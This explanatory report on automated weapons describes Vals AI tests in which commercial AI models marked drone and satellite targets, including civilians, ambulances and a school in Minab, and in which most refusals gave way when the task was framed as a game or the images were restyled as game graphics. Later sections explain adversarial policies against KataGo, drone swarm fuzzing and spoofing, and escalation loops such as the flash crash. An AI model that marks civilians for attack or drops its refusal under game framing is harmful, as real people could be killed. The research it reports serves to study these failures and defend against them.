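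Models of this kind also misidentify targets when no enemy is trying to deceive them. In *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Vals AI, an independent evaluator of AI systems, describes three tests of commercial models. In the first, models were asked to mark targets in drone images, most of them computer-generated scenes of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. In the second, they surveyed an area with a simulated drone and reported whether people were visible. If a model reported people, it usually then saw images of the resulting strike. In the third, models marked and ranked targets in real satellite images of Minab, an Iranian city where a school stands next to a military complex. A US strike on the school in February 2026 killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

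Models rarely refused, and no automatic filter blocked a request. In the drone images, models often marked civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers. Most models in the survey continued after seeing casualties. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra continued through all 30 locations, and 20 of its reports led to an image of the aftermath.

Models that refused usually complied once the researchers said the task was a game. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* reports that GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in 6% of responses to the drone images under ordinary instructions and in 92% when told the images came from a video game. Restyling one sequence to look like game graphics had a similar effect, cutting refusals by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from about 90% to about 20%.

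Under ordinary instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school as a target in 22 of 32 trials, more often than any other model. It did so in 23 of 32 when the task was presented as a game. With so few trials, its long-run rate under ordinary instructions could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 82%, so the difference between 22 and 23 is not meaningful. OpenAI's three models never marked the school under ordinary instructions but did so in 28% to 41% of trials when the task was presented as a game, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* notes that a wall visible in the images had separated the school from the military complex for years. The tests do not show that any of these models was involved in the real strike.

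AI models' willingness to mark targets had also changed quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its satellite responses, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92%, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said the uses in the test broke its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were developing more safeguards.

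Vals AI did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of war, or test how well the models would work in a deployed weapon. A high rate of marking targets mainly shows that a model will take part. The marks on the school and on ambulances are better evidence of misidentification, though the requests gave the models much less information than a military analyst should have. The game story also comes from the user's instructions, which an enemy normally cannot access. The restyled images are closer to an enemy's situation, because changing only the appearance of the scene changed what the model did.

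These models are still too slow and need too much computing power to guide most drones in flight. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that Vals sees a more immediate risk in using them to label large amounts of combat video, which developers could then use to train smaller targeting systems. Mistakes in those labels could pass into every drone trained on them.

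### Lawful ruses and misdirected fire

The law of war has long allowed armies to deceive each other. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine, gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples of lawful ruses. The article makes no exception for deceiving a machine, so a wooden decoy launcher or a patterned sheet on a tank is lawful in principle.

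The same article prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by winning and betraying their confidence that the law obliges them to spare someone. Soldiers who pose as civilians to open fire commit perfidy. The boundary is less clear when the deception targets image recognition. Adhikari and colleagues mention an earlier study in which patches made a classifier label a naval vessel as civilian. If a crew used such a patch to get close enough to attack, but the ship still looked like a warship to human observers, a court would have to decide whose confidence the crew had betrayed.

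One answer is that the confidence belongs to the commander who relied on the software. The opposite answer, that only a human observer can be deceived in this sense, would leave armies free to deceive machines by imitating civilians. Weapon designers would then have a reason to give less weight to civilian appearance, which would endanger real civilians. The first answer therefore fits the purpose of the rule better, though the treaty's drafters did not have such software in mind. Misuse of the red cross emblem is a simpler case, because Article 38 prohibits it even if nobody dies.

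Being deceived by the enemy does not by itself free a side of responsibility when its weapon hits civilians. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that this duty covers the whole targeting process, including software's classification of objects. A commander who knows that the enemy is using decoys in a town, and still launches weapons that cannot tell decoys from civilian vehicles, may well have broken this duty. A commander who took all feasible precautions but was deceived in a way they could not have foreseen probably has not, since the law judges commanders by the information reasonably available at the time.

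The deceiving side must also take constant care to spare civilians in its operations, so it should not put a decoy launcher beside an occupied school. If it deliberately guides an enemy drone into a market, it has in substance attacked the market with someone else's weapon, though lawyers could still dispute this because the protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. The case is harder when the defender only wants the drone to miss, as Russia may have when it sent false navigation signals near its Baltic ports. The defender may be entitled to protect the target but can foresee that the drone will come down somewhere else.

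Both sides can be at fault for the same deaths, because one side's violation does not release the other from its obligations. Convicting a person of a war crime is harder, since prosecutors generally have to prove what the accused knew or intended. Physical evidence may also disappear. Burbano and colleagues consider an attacker who shows a misleading message on a removable display and then deletes the message. The only trace might then be in the images the drone recorded before it exploded.

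## Behavioural hacking, or exploiting what a weapon predictably does

An enemy can also make a weapon do harm without a false target or signal. Suppose two armies use the same type of air-defence radar. One army orders its crews in a border area to keep their radars off, then launches anti-radar drones that attack any radar of that type in the area. The enemy switches its own radars off too and sends a few aircraft towards those crews, who switch their radars on to defend themselves. The drones then attack their own side's radars.

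The trick with the radars is an example of behavioural hacking, in which an enemy turns a system's predictable responses against its owner. The drones have identified the radar type correctly, and nobody has tampered with their software. A better sensor can recognise a wooden decoy, but it would not stop this trick, because the fault lies in the rule the drones follow.

The damage from behavioural hacking may be as small as a wasted missile. At the other extreme, Scharre lists enemy manipulation of behaviour among the possible causes of mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack friendly forces.

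### The best reply to a fixed policy

A policy is a rule that specifies what a system does in every situation, or how likely it is to take each possible action. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, model an attack on such a system as a game between two players. At each step both of them act, and the next situation depends on both actions:

next situation = T(s, a, w)

Here s is the current situation, a is the attacker's action, w is the weapon's action, and T describes how the world responds, which may involve chance. If the weapon follows a fixed policy π, its action depends only on the situation, so the attacker can replace w with π(s):

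next situation = T(s, a, π(s))

The only free choice left is the attacker's. The weapon has become part of the environment, like the wind, and the attacker looks for the way of acting that gives the largest expected total gain:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r is the gain at one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later gains less weight. The attacker can search for the answer by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that increased the gain. The attacker needs to watch what the weapon does but doesn't need to know how it works inside. The result is an adversarial policy, a way of acting trained to defeat one particular automated opponent by exploiting its weaknesses.

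The model assumes that the weapon does not change while the attacker is learning. Gleave and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that developers normally validate a safety-critical system and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. Freezing the system also gives an attacker time to study it.

### A game with decoys

A simple game shows how much an enemy can gain from knowing the policy. In each round, the enemy sends either a decoy or a real attack, and the defender's weapon cannot tell them apart. The table gives the defender's losses, which are also the enemy's gains.

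| | Enemy sends a decoy | Enemy sends a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon engages | 1 | 0 |
| Weapon ignores it | 0 | 10 |

If the weapon always engages, the enemy does best by sending only decoys, and the defender loses 1 per round. If it never engages, the enemy does best by sending only real attacks, and the defender loses 10 per round.

The defender can also randomise. If the weapon engages with probability p, the defender loses p on average to a decoy and 10 × (1 − p) to a real attack. The enemy will choose whichever loss is larger, so the defender does best by making them equal, at about 0.91 each when p = 10/11. No other policy guarantees a smaller loss. A policy's exploitability is the difference between its loss against the enemy's best reply and this minimum. For a weapon that always engages, it is only 0.09.

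Randomising therefore reduces the defender's expected loss by just 9%. In general, if engaging a decoy causes a loss of a and ignoring a real attack causes a loss of b, the smallest expected loss the defender can guarantee is ab / (a + b). Compared with always engaging, this reduces the loss by a fraction a / (a + b). The reduction is small whenever a missed attack is much worse than a wasted shot. It grows when ammunition runs low. If wasting the last interceptor lets the next missile through, engaging a decoy also causes a loss of 10. The weapon should then engage half the time, which cuts the expected loss from 10 to 5.

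Better identification usually helps more than randomness. If the software could reject 30% of decoys without missing any real attacks, a weapon that engaged everything else would lose at most 0.70 per round, with no randomness.

The game also assumes that the enemy can send real attacks as easily as decoys. If only one object in 20 could be a real attack, the defender would lose an average of 0.5 per round by ignoring everything and 0.95 by engaging everything. Few commanders would accept a weapon that ignored every attack, but the comparison shows why an enemy's stock of real missiles matters as much as its knowledge of the policy.

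### The predictability dilemma

For Scharre, controlling an autonomous system means being able to predict what it will do, including when it will fail, and to correct it if it does something else. Once a weapon with no radio link is in the air, the operator can no longer correct it and has to rely on prediction. But the more accurately the operator can predict its behaviour, the more an enemy with the same knowledge can exploit it.

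Randomising the decision to attack makes a weapon harder for both the enemy and its owner to predict, and the problems this causes the owner outweigh a gain of 9%. If 110 weapons each followed the best policy in the decoy game and each met a real attack, the commander should expect about ten of them to do nothing, without knowing which ten. After a missed attack, investigators would struggle to tell a random choice from a fault. Testing would also take longer. One trial shows what a weapon with a fixed rule does in a given situation, but it would take roughly 800 trials to establish that a weapon engages 91% of the time, give or take two percentage points.

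One solution is to keep the policy secret, so that the commander can predict the weapon but the enemy cannot. This works until the enemy recovers an unencrypted computer, as Ukraine did in Zaporizhzhia, or has watched enough of the weapons to predict them. Human forces face the same problem when their rules become known. For example, Estonia announced that it would not risk shots affecting Russian territory, so an enemy can work out where a drone is safest.

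A more promising way is to randomise details that do not determine what the weapon attacks. The hypothetical drone that circles gunfire for ten minutes always gives enemy trucks time to cross the valley, which takes them eight minutes. If it circled for a random time between two and 18 minutes, the average would still be ten, but in about 38% of attempts the drone would leave before the trucks had crossed. Its commander would still know that it never circles for more than 18 minutes and that its rule for choosing targets has not changed.

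This doesn't remove the dilemma, because the enemy can still draw the drone away. Changing the timing also would not have saved the radar crews in the first example. Their army would have had to change the targeting rule, for instance by excluding the places where its own crews were stationed.

### Winning by falling over

The experiments on adversarial policies concern a harder case, in which the system's policy is a neural network and there is no written rule for an enemy to look for. Gleave and colleagues asked whether an opponent that only moved its own body, without altering the data, could cause the kind of errors that adversarial examples cause.

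One team used simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained to compete with each other. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normally trained blocker won 47% of the time. The team then trained a new blocker against the same runner, which was no longer learning, and the new blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner lost its balance or failed to advance.

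The team then replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a constant value. The runner now won 99% of games against the blocker that lay contorted on the ground, but it did worse than before against the ordinary blocker, losing 78%. The contorted blocker had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed, even though every observation was accurate. An opponent that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games, so the particular positions mattered.

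The attack worked better against some victims than others. In simulated sumo wrestling, where falling means losing, the adversarial opponent learned to kneel in the centre. One wrestler fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but the kneeling opponent won only 62% and 45% of bouts against two others, less than ordinary opponents did. Four-legged robots, whose bodies have fewer joints to observe, were also much less vulnerable than humanoids. Retraining a victim against its attacker protected it from that attacker, but when the team repeated the search, they found another attacker that won by physically getting in the way.

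### A novice that beats a superhuman Go program

These simulated robots were clumsy, so a more capable system might not share their weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Their target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human. The attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. During games, it could only make legal moves.

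The first successful attacker made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. The team added a rule that prevented this, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the patched program. It lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring of KataGo stones that this creates. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before.

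KataGo chooses moves by searching ahead, and more search makes it stronger. The table shows how often the attacker won against the version without the added rule.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Because the attacker played only 50 games at that level, its long-run win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%, but even at 58% it would win more games than it lost.

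The attacker plays Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked at about novice level over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. KataGo's high average score against ordinary opponents was therefore almost useless for predicting how it would do against an opponent that had studied it.

Another of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, and also won after giving it nine free stones at the start. This may be the most worrying result for military use, because although the search needed a great deal of computing, a person could understand and carry out the trick it found.

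### Why patches did not last

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained the trap. After about five months, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even though that version used very little search. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same version when that version used 4,096 search steps.

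*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first, from KataGo's developer, was a later version of the program that had trained on such positions for longer. It never lost to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 92% of games, with only 8% as much computing used for its training as for the defence's. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at a moderate level of search.

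For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained the program against the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker against the improved program. The final program beat all the earlier attackers, but one more round of training produced an attacker that won 90% of games against it. Even when the program used the most search the team tested, the same attacker won 42%.

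The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's network processes small neighbourhoods of the board first, and its developer had suggested that this might explain why it misjudged large rings. The team built a strong program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. An attacker beat it in 78% of games, again with a ring.

The defences helped somewhat. Protecting the program against any one known attack took little computing, and in the arms race the attackers used 18 times as much computing as the defenders. One attacker won 81% of games against the final program at a moderate level of search, but only 4% when the program searched eight times as much. But the team could not teach the program what amateurs understand, that any surrounded ring is in danger. It seemed to learn only about particular rings.

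Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could instead update itself while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. This is sensible for a Go program, but a weapon that updated itself in combat would no longer be the version that testers had approved, and the enemy's behaviour would supply part of its training data. An enemy could stage harmless events to train the weapon into a bad habit. Releasing tested updates at short intervals would avoid this, though the weapon would remain predictable between updates.

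*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attacks through a neutral participant in a shared environment rather than a direct opponent. A military equivalent might be a civilian vehicle that the weapon has to avoid. The paper also criticises an earlier method in which the attacker controls one member of a cooperating team. In its experiments, making one member act at random sharply raised the team's failure rate, so some of the earlier method's apparent success may be due only to the loss of a teammate.

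### Searching drone swarms for flaws

Studies of drone swarms are more directly relevant to weapons, because the attacker has to exploit how machines move through physical space. In a typical swarm, each drone receives its neighbours' positions and weighs several aims, such as reaching the destination, staying with the group and avoiding collisions. An enemy can look for situations in which these aims conflict and the drone prioritises the wrong one.

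Jung, Ahad and colleagues, in *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, automated this search. Their tool adds one or more hostile drones to a simulated mission and varies where they start and how they fly. The hostile drones cannot send messages to the swarm or deliberately ram it. They can only fly nearby, for example to chase one drone or separate two others. The swarm detects a real object and responds as programmed, so this is behavioural hacking without spoofing. A mission counts as a failure if it takes more than twice the normal time or one of the swarm's drones crashes into another or into an obstacle.

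The team tested four published algorithms for navigation, search and rescue, each for 24 hours, with swarms of 4 to 15 drones. It found 42 flaws, and the algorithms' developers acknowledged all of them. In one algorithm, the pull towards the group grew with distance until it exceeded the push away from obstacles, so a separated drone flew into a wall on its way back. Another kept assigning tasks to crashed drones and then waited indefinitely for them to finish.

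Many of the repairs took only a few lines of code, but they sometimes interfered with each other. In the navigation algorithm, one repair made the swarm wait for slow drones and another made the drones avoid obstacles more strongly. Together they often left the swarm stuck until the researchers adjusted the settings. After that, another 24 hours of testing found no flaws in this algorithm, though the experience with Go suggests that a different kind of search might still find some.

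The 42 flaws do not show how common such weaknesses are in military swarms. The team started with 26 algorithms it could run and excluded 22 because their drones did not really cooperate or the simulation did not allow outside objects. The remaining four came from academic projects and were not designed to withstand an enemy. *RSFuzz* (2024) takes a similar approach, with hostile drones that interfere without contact.

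A second line of research uses spoofing to exploit a drone swarm's predictable behaviour. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) built SwarmFuzz, a tool that gives one simulated drone a false GPS position only 5 or 10 metres from the true one. Many spoofing checks ignore errors this small, because ordinary GPS can be that far out. The drone shifts slightly and reports the false position to its neighbours. Another drone then moves to keep the formation and hits an obstacle. The cause is hard to trace because the drone that crashes has received no false satellite signal.

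The tool found a way to cause a collision in 48.8% of simulated missions with one widely used algorithm, but in none with a second. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) describes an improved version that succeeded in 60.2% of missions with the first algorithm and 86.5% with the second, so the earlier version's failure was poor evidence that the second algorithm was safe. These figures count missions in which a long search found at least one successful attack, so a single attempt would succeed far less often.

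Larger swarms were more vulnerable. With the first algorithm and a false shift of 5 metres, the improved tool succeeded in 28% of missions with five drones and 83% with fifteen. When each drone reacts to its neighbours, a larger swarm has more ways for one drone's error to affect another, even though swarms are supposed to be robust because they can lose members and continue.

Both versions of the tool assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, the route and the position of the obstacle, and can spoof one drone without affecting the others. All the tests took place in a simulator. Yeke, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, also tested small real drones. They found five design flaws in two collision-avoidance algorithms, and a single piece of false data could push drones off course or make them collide. Because these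 attacks also depend on false data, they provide less evidence about behavioural hacking alone than the work of Jung and colleagues does.

### How much carries over to war

In some ways, it is easy to build a robust system for Go. The rules never change, the opponent can only place a stone or pass, and KataGo had played millions of games against itself, a strong opponent. A weapon must handle more kinds of situation with much less experience of them, so a learned targeting or navigation policy very likely has a comparable weakness.

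Finding the weakness can take extensive practice against the system. Gleave and colleagues gave each attacker 20 million time steps of practice and unlimited access to the victim's actions. Wang and colleagues' main attacker needed about 2,200 days of computing on one graphics processor. A state could do that in about three weeks with 100 processors, but it would also need a copy of the weapon's software and a simulator accurate enough for the exploit to work against the real weapon. Without these, every trial is a real encounter that may kill people or destroy equipment, and the enemy often cannot tell why the weapon acted as it did.

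An attacker can practise on a similar system instead. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker only on KataGo, then tried it against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against one and 3.5% against the other, which is low but still remarkable for a novice. Such rates may be enough if each attempt takes few resources and a success is valuable. At 3.5%, 20 independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. However, each failure could alert the defender, a risk missing from the Go tests because the programs played each game separately.

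Capturing a weapon would make behavioural hacking easier. An army that recovered working software could query it as often as it liked, the same access Wang and colleagues had. It would still have to imitate the camera images, terrain and weather the weapon would meet in flight. Encrypting the software, or making it erase itself after a crash, would therefore help protect against behavioural hacking, even though the attack itself involves no break-in.

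Simple weapons need much less study. Beskrestnov estimates that dozens of autonomous Molniya drones fly in one sector every day, which would give Ukrainian forces hundreds of flights a month to observe. They could learn simple patterns from these flights, such as how long a drone circles, but probably not the kind of weakness that took millions of practice steps to find.

The defences in Go worked well against known attacks, so an army that notices an exploit can probably stop that version of it. An enemy who expects this has a reason to save a good exploit for an important battle, when it could make many identical weapons fail at once. Testing the weapons against ordinary enemy behaviour would not reveal the exploit beforehand.

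### Evidence from the battlefield

None of the best-documented combat failures of autonomous and automated weapons is a confirmed case of behavioural hacking. Nobody has shown that an enemy influenced the Zaporizhzhia strike. Ukraine's wooden rocket launchers were decoys, and if Russia diverted drones into Estonia, it did so by interfering with their navigation. A clearer precedent comes from finance, where a trader manipulated automated rivals on the US futures market in 2010.

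The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that armies do not try this, because a successful attempt would be hard to recognise. The weapon's records would show accurate data, intact software and a decision that followed the rules. Its owner might blame bad luck or a poor rule, and the enemy would have good reason to keep quiet while the trick still worked. A pattern would be more convincing than a single incident, for example if drones of one type repeatedly left the same road just before enemy trucks used it, and captured orders describing the trick would be conclusive.

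## When opposing systems react to each other

Automated systems can also do damage when nobody is trying to deceive or exploit them. When two systems react to each other, each reaction changes what the other does next, and the outcome may be one that neither owner would have chosen. Two booksellers provided an unusually clear example in 2011.

### A $23 million book about flies

A researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new ones cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen followed the prices and worked out the sellers' rules (*Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

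Each rule makes sense on its own. The seller profnath presumably wanted to offer the cheapest copy by a tiny margin. Eisen suspects that bordeebook did not own the book and hoped its better customer ratings would attract a buyer despite its higher price. It would then have had to buy a copy from someone else, so it needed a price well above profnath's. Neither seller had set a maximum price.

Together, the two rules multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268 in each round, so it doubled about every three rounds. After Eisen had followed the prices for a day, bordeebook was asking $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at this rate give almost exactly the peak of $23,698,655.93, which the book reached on 18 April. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97.

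Someone had evidently been slow to notice. If bordeebook's price had started at $100, it would have taken about 52 daily rounds to reach the peak.

### When a loop grows

The same calculation works for any two systems that respond in proportion to each other. If one responds with a units for each unit from its opponent, and the opponent responds with b units for each of those, then:

level after n rounds = starting level × (a × b)ⁿ

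The level grows if a × b is greater than 1, stays the same if it equals 1, and shrinks towards zero if it is less than 1. Neither owner can tell from its own rule alone which will happen. For example, profnath's rule always undercut its rival. If bordeebook had charged only 0.1% more than profnath, the product would have been 0.9993 and prices would have slowly fallen.

For weapons, a and b could be the number of shots each side fires for every shot it receives. In the table, side A accidentally fires ten shots and side B's weapons return fire. The figures are averages, so they include fractions of a shot.

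| A's shots per shot received | B's shots per shot received | Product | A's fire in one round, after ten rounds | A's total shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 62 | Until ammunition runs out |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 | Until ammunition runs out |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 20 |

Even an exchange that dies away can do a lot of harm. If a × b is 0.9 and A accidentally fires ten shots, A ends up firing 100 in total and B fires 60. A's total is the first salvo divided by 1 − a × b, so it rises steeply as a × b approaches 1.

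Counting errors can push restrained rules past the threshold. If both sides program their weapons to fire 0.9 shots for each one received, the product is 0.81, which should calm the exchange. But if each side's sensors overcount the enemy's shots by 20%, each side actually fires 1.08 shots for each one received. The product is then 1.17, and the fighting grows despite the rules both sides chose.

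The number of weapons on each side also affects whether an exchange of fire escalates. If each weapon fires 0.3 shots for every enemy shot it detects, then with one weapon on each side the product of the two sides' response rates is 0.09, and the firing dies out. With four on each side, all replying to every shot without coordinating, each side fires 1.2 shots per enemy shot. The product is then 1.44, and the firing can escalate. A test of one weapon against another would not reveal this risk.

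Alert levels rise in fixed steps. If one state always matches its rival's level and the rival always stays one level higher, both will climb one level per round until they reach the top. If each state only matches the other, a single false reading can raise both by one level, and neither state's rule brings them back down.

This model can show how two acceptable rules combine badly, but it leaves out too much to predict the course of a battle. It counts shots but not what they hit, although one missile that kills fifty soldiers may provoke a larger response than twenty that land in a field. It assumes that a and b stay constant, whereas commanders can change the rules or order their forces to stop. A heavy reply may destroy the weapons that would have fired next, or persuade the other side to give up. Many real rules also call for no response to small provocations.

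### The flash crash, minute by minute

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The main account of the crash is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), a joint report by the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was worth roughly $50,000.

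Investors were already nervous about Greece's debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The regulators did not name the investor, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) says it was widely identified as the asset manager Waddell & Reed. The company had said in May that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

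The table combines the regulators' timeline with buy-order figures from *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation.

| Time (Eastern) | What happened | Contracts that buyers were offering to take |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | Trading opened amid worries about Greece | About 100,000 |
| 2:32 | The sell program started | Fewer than 50,000 |
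| 2:40 | The steepest fall was about to begin | About 15,000 |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price fell by about 3% | Falling fast |
| 2:45:27 | The price was more than 5% below its level at 2:41 | About 1,000 |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's safeguard paused trading | Fewer than 1,050 |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed and the price stabilised | |
| 2:51 | The sell program finished | |
| 3:08 | The price was almost back to its earlier level | |

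The sell program was set to supply 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly it completed the order. It finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

High volume usually means there are many buyers, but much of that afternoon's volume came from high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. They bought contracts from the sell program and quickly resold them, often to each other. Regulators called this "hot-potato" trading (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). In 14 seconds just before the pause, these traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The resales raised the volume, and the sell program responded by selling faster. *Positive Feedback and the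 Flash Crash* (2010) identifies this positive feedback as the source of the crash.

The same condition for growth applies here. If each contract the program sold led to k contracts of trading in the next minute, the product would be 0.09 × k, and volume would keep growing if k exceeded 11. A smaller k would still speed up the sale. At k = 5, volume would settle at about 1.8 times its level without the program. Nobody has published a value of k for that afternoon, so these figures are only illustrative.

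### How a five-second pause helped

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades. The safeguard stopped trading when a chain of automatic orders was about to move the price by more than six index points. For the next five seconds, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. An auction then set a new starting price.

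The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 while the price was recovering. The shortage of buyers must therefore have contributed to the crash, as well as the volume of selling. The pause probably helped by giving buyers time to return, though we can't tell from a single event whether they would have returned without it.

It did not stop the trouble from spreading. Traders had been buying cheap E-mini contracts and selling the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock market. Firms that normally bought shares there also had automatic limits on losses, holdings and the speed of price changes. Staff at some of these firms told Berman's colleagues that they cut back or stopped trading because they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. Stopping was prudent for each firm, but so many stopped,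 at different moments, that sellers had hardly anyone to trade with.

Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. Berman calculated that about $25 million of purchases when the shares were down 23% would have absorbed the selling, but the buyers did not appear. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, including some at a penny a share.

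### The argument over what caused it

CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) responded to the report in *Crash Cart*, concluding that there was "no one culprit". Much of the later argument is about how much the large sale contributed and whether high-frequency traders made things worse.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. The statistical relationship between high-frequency traders' buying and selling and price changes was the same during the crash as on the earlier days, but it changed for slower market makers, who also buy and resell within the day. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the program was trying to sell. They could trade contracts with each other, but they could not hold enough to absorb the program's sales.

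This is the best evidence that the crash could have happened without a faulty program. The high-frequency programs appear to have traded as usual in a market that could no longer absorb their trades. The evidence is not fully independent, because three of the four researchers had worked for or under contract to the CFTC during the research, and the fourth had been an employee. The official account of events in the E-mini also drew on an early version of their paper. In the stock market, where 17 high-frequency firms accounted for 40% to 50% of trading by value, Berman found that these firms had followed the wave of selling down but had not directly caused it.

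Other researchers dispute the role of the large sale. Kirilenko and colleagues summarise an analysis by the data company Nanex, which argued that the program never placed orders at prices a buyer could accept immediately. If so, it could hardly have pushed the price down by itself. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half the sale's orders were market orders, which accept the best price available. They also argued that the usual link between the price of the E-mini and that of a fund holding the same shares may have broken down.

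In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with manipulating the E-mini market on the day of the crash and on other days. He had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel before anyone accepted them, a practice legally known as "spoofing". Other traders' programs treated these orders as a sign that the price would fall, and he profited from their reaction. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

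His conviction does not establish that he caused the crash. He used the same tactic for years without producing another one, so his orders were clearly not enough on their own, though they may have weakened a fragile market. The case suggests that a loop between opposing weapons might not be accidental, since an enemy who understands how the two systems react to each other could deliberately start one or strengthen one already under way.

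### A ship's gun and a cloud of chaff

Military systems have also combined in ways their operators did not intend. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces near the Kuwaiti coast. At 4:52 a.m., an Iraqi battery fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)*, one soon fell into the sea and the other flew towards the Missouri at about 310 metres per second. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down.

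The Missouri had also launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that reflects radar and can draw a missile away from a ship. The frigate USS Jarrett was three to five kilometres away with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. According to the US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the gun fired a short burst at the chaff. About four rounds hit the Missouri. One went through the ship's thin upper plating and a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt.

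The US Department of Defense says the gun "malfunctioned" but gives no cause. Chaff imitates a target on radar, so the gun may have worked as designed and mistaken the cloud for a missile. The Missouri's own four Phalanx guns were also in automatic mode but did not fire, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. Chaff evidently did not always trigger the gun, but the Missouri's guns may have had a different view of the cloud.

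An enemy missile set off the sequence, but the gun and the ship it hit both belonged to the US Navy. In another friendly-fire incident, in 2003, a US pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to his F-16, though he made the decision to fire himself. Neither case involved automated systems repeatedly responding to each other, since the Jarrett's gun reacted once and its burst did not start an exchange.

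### The missiles that hit Atlantic Conveyor

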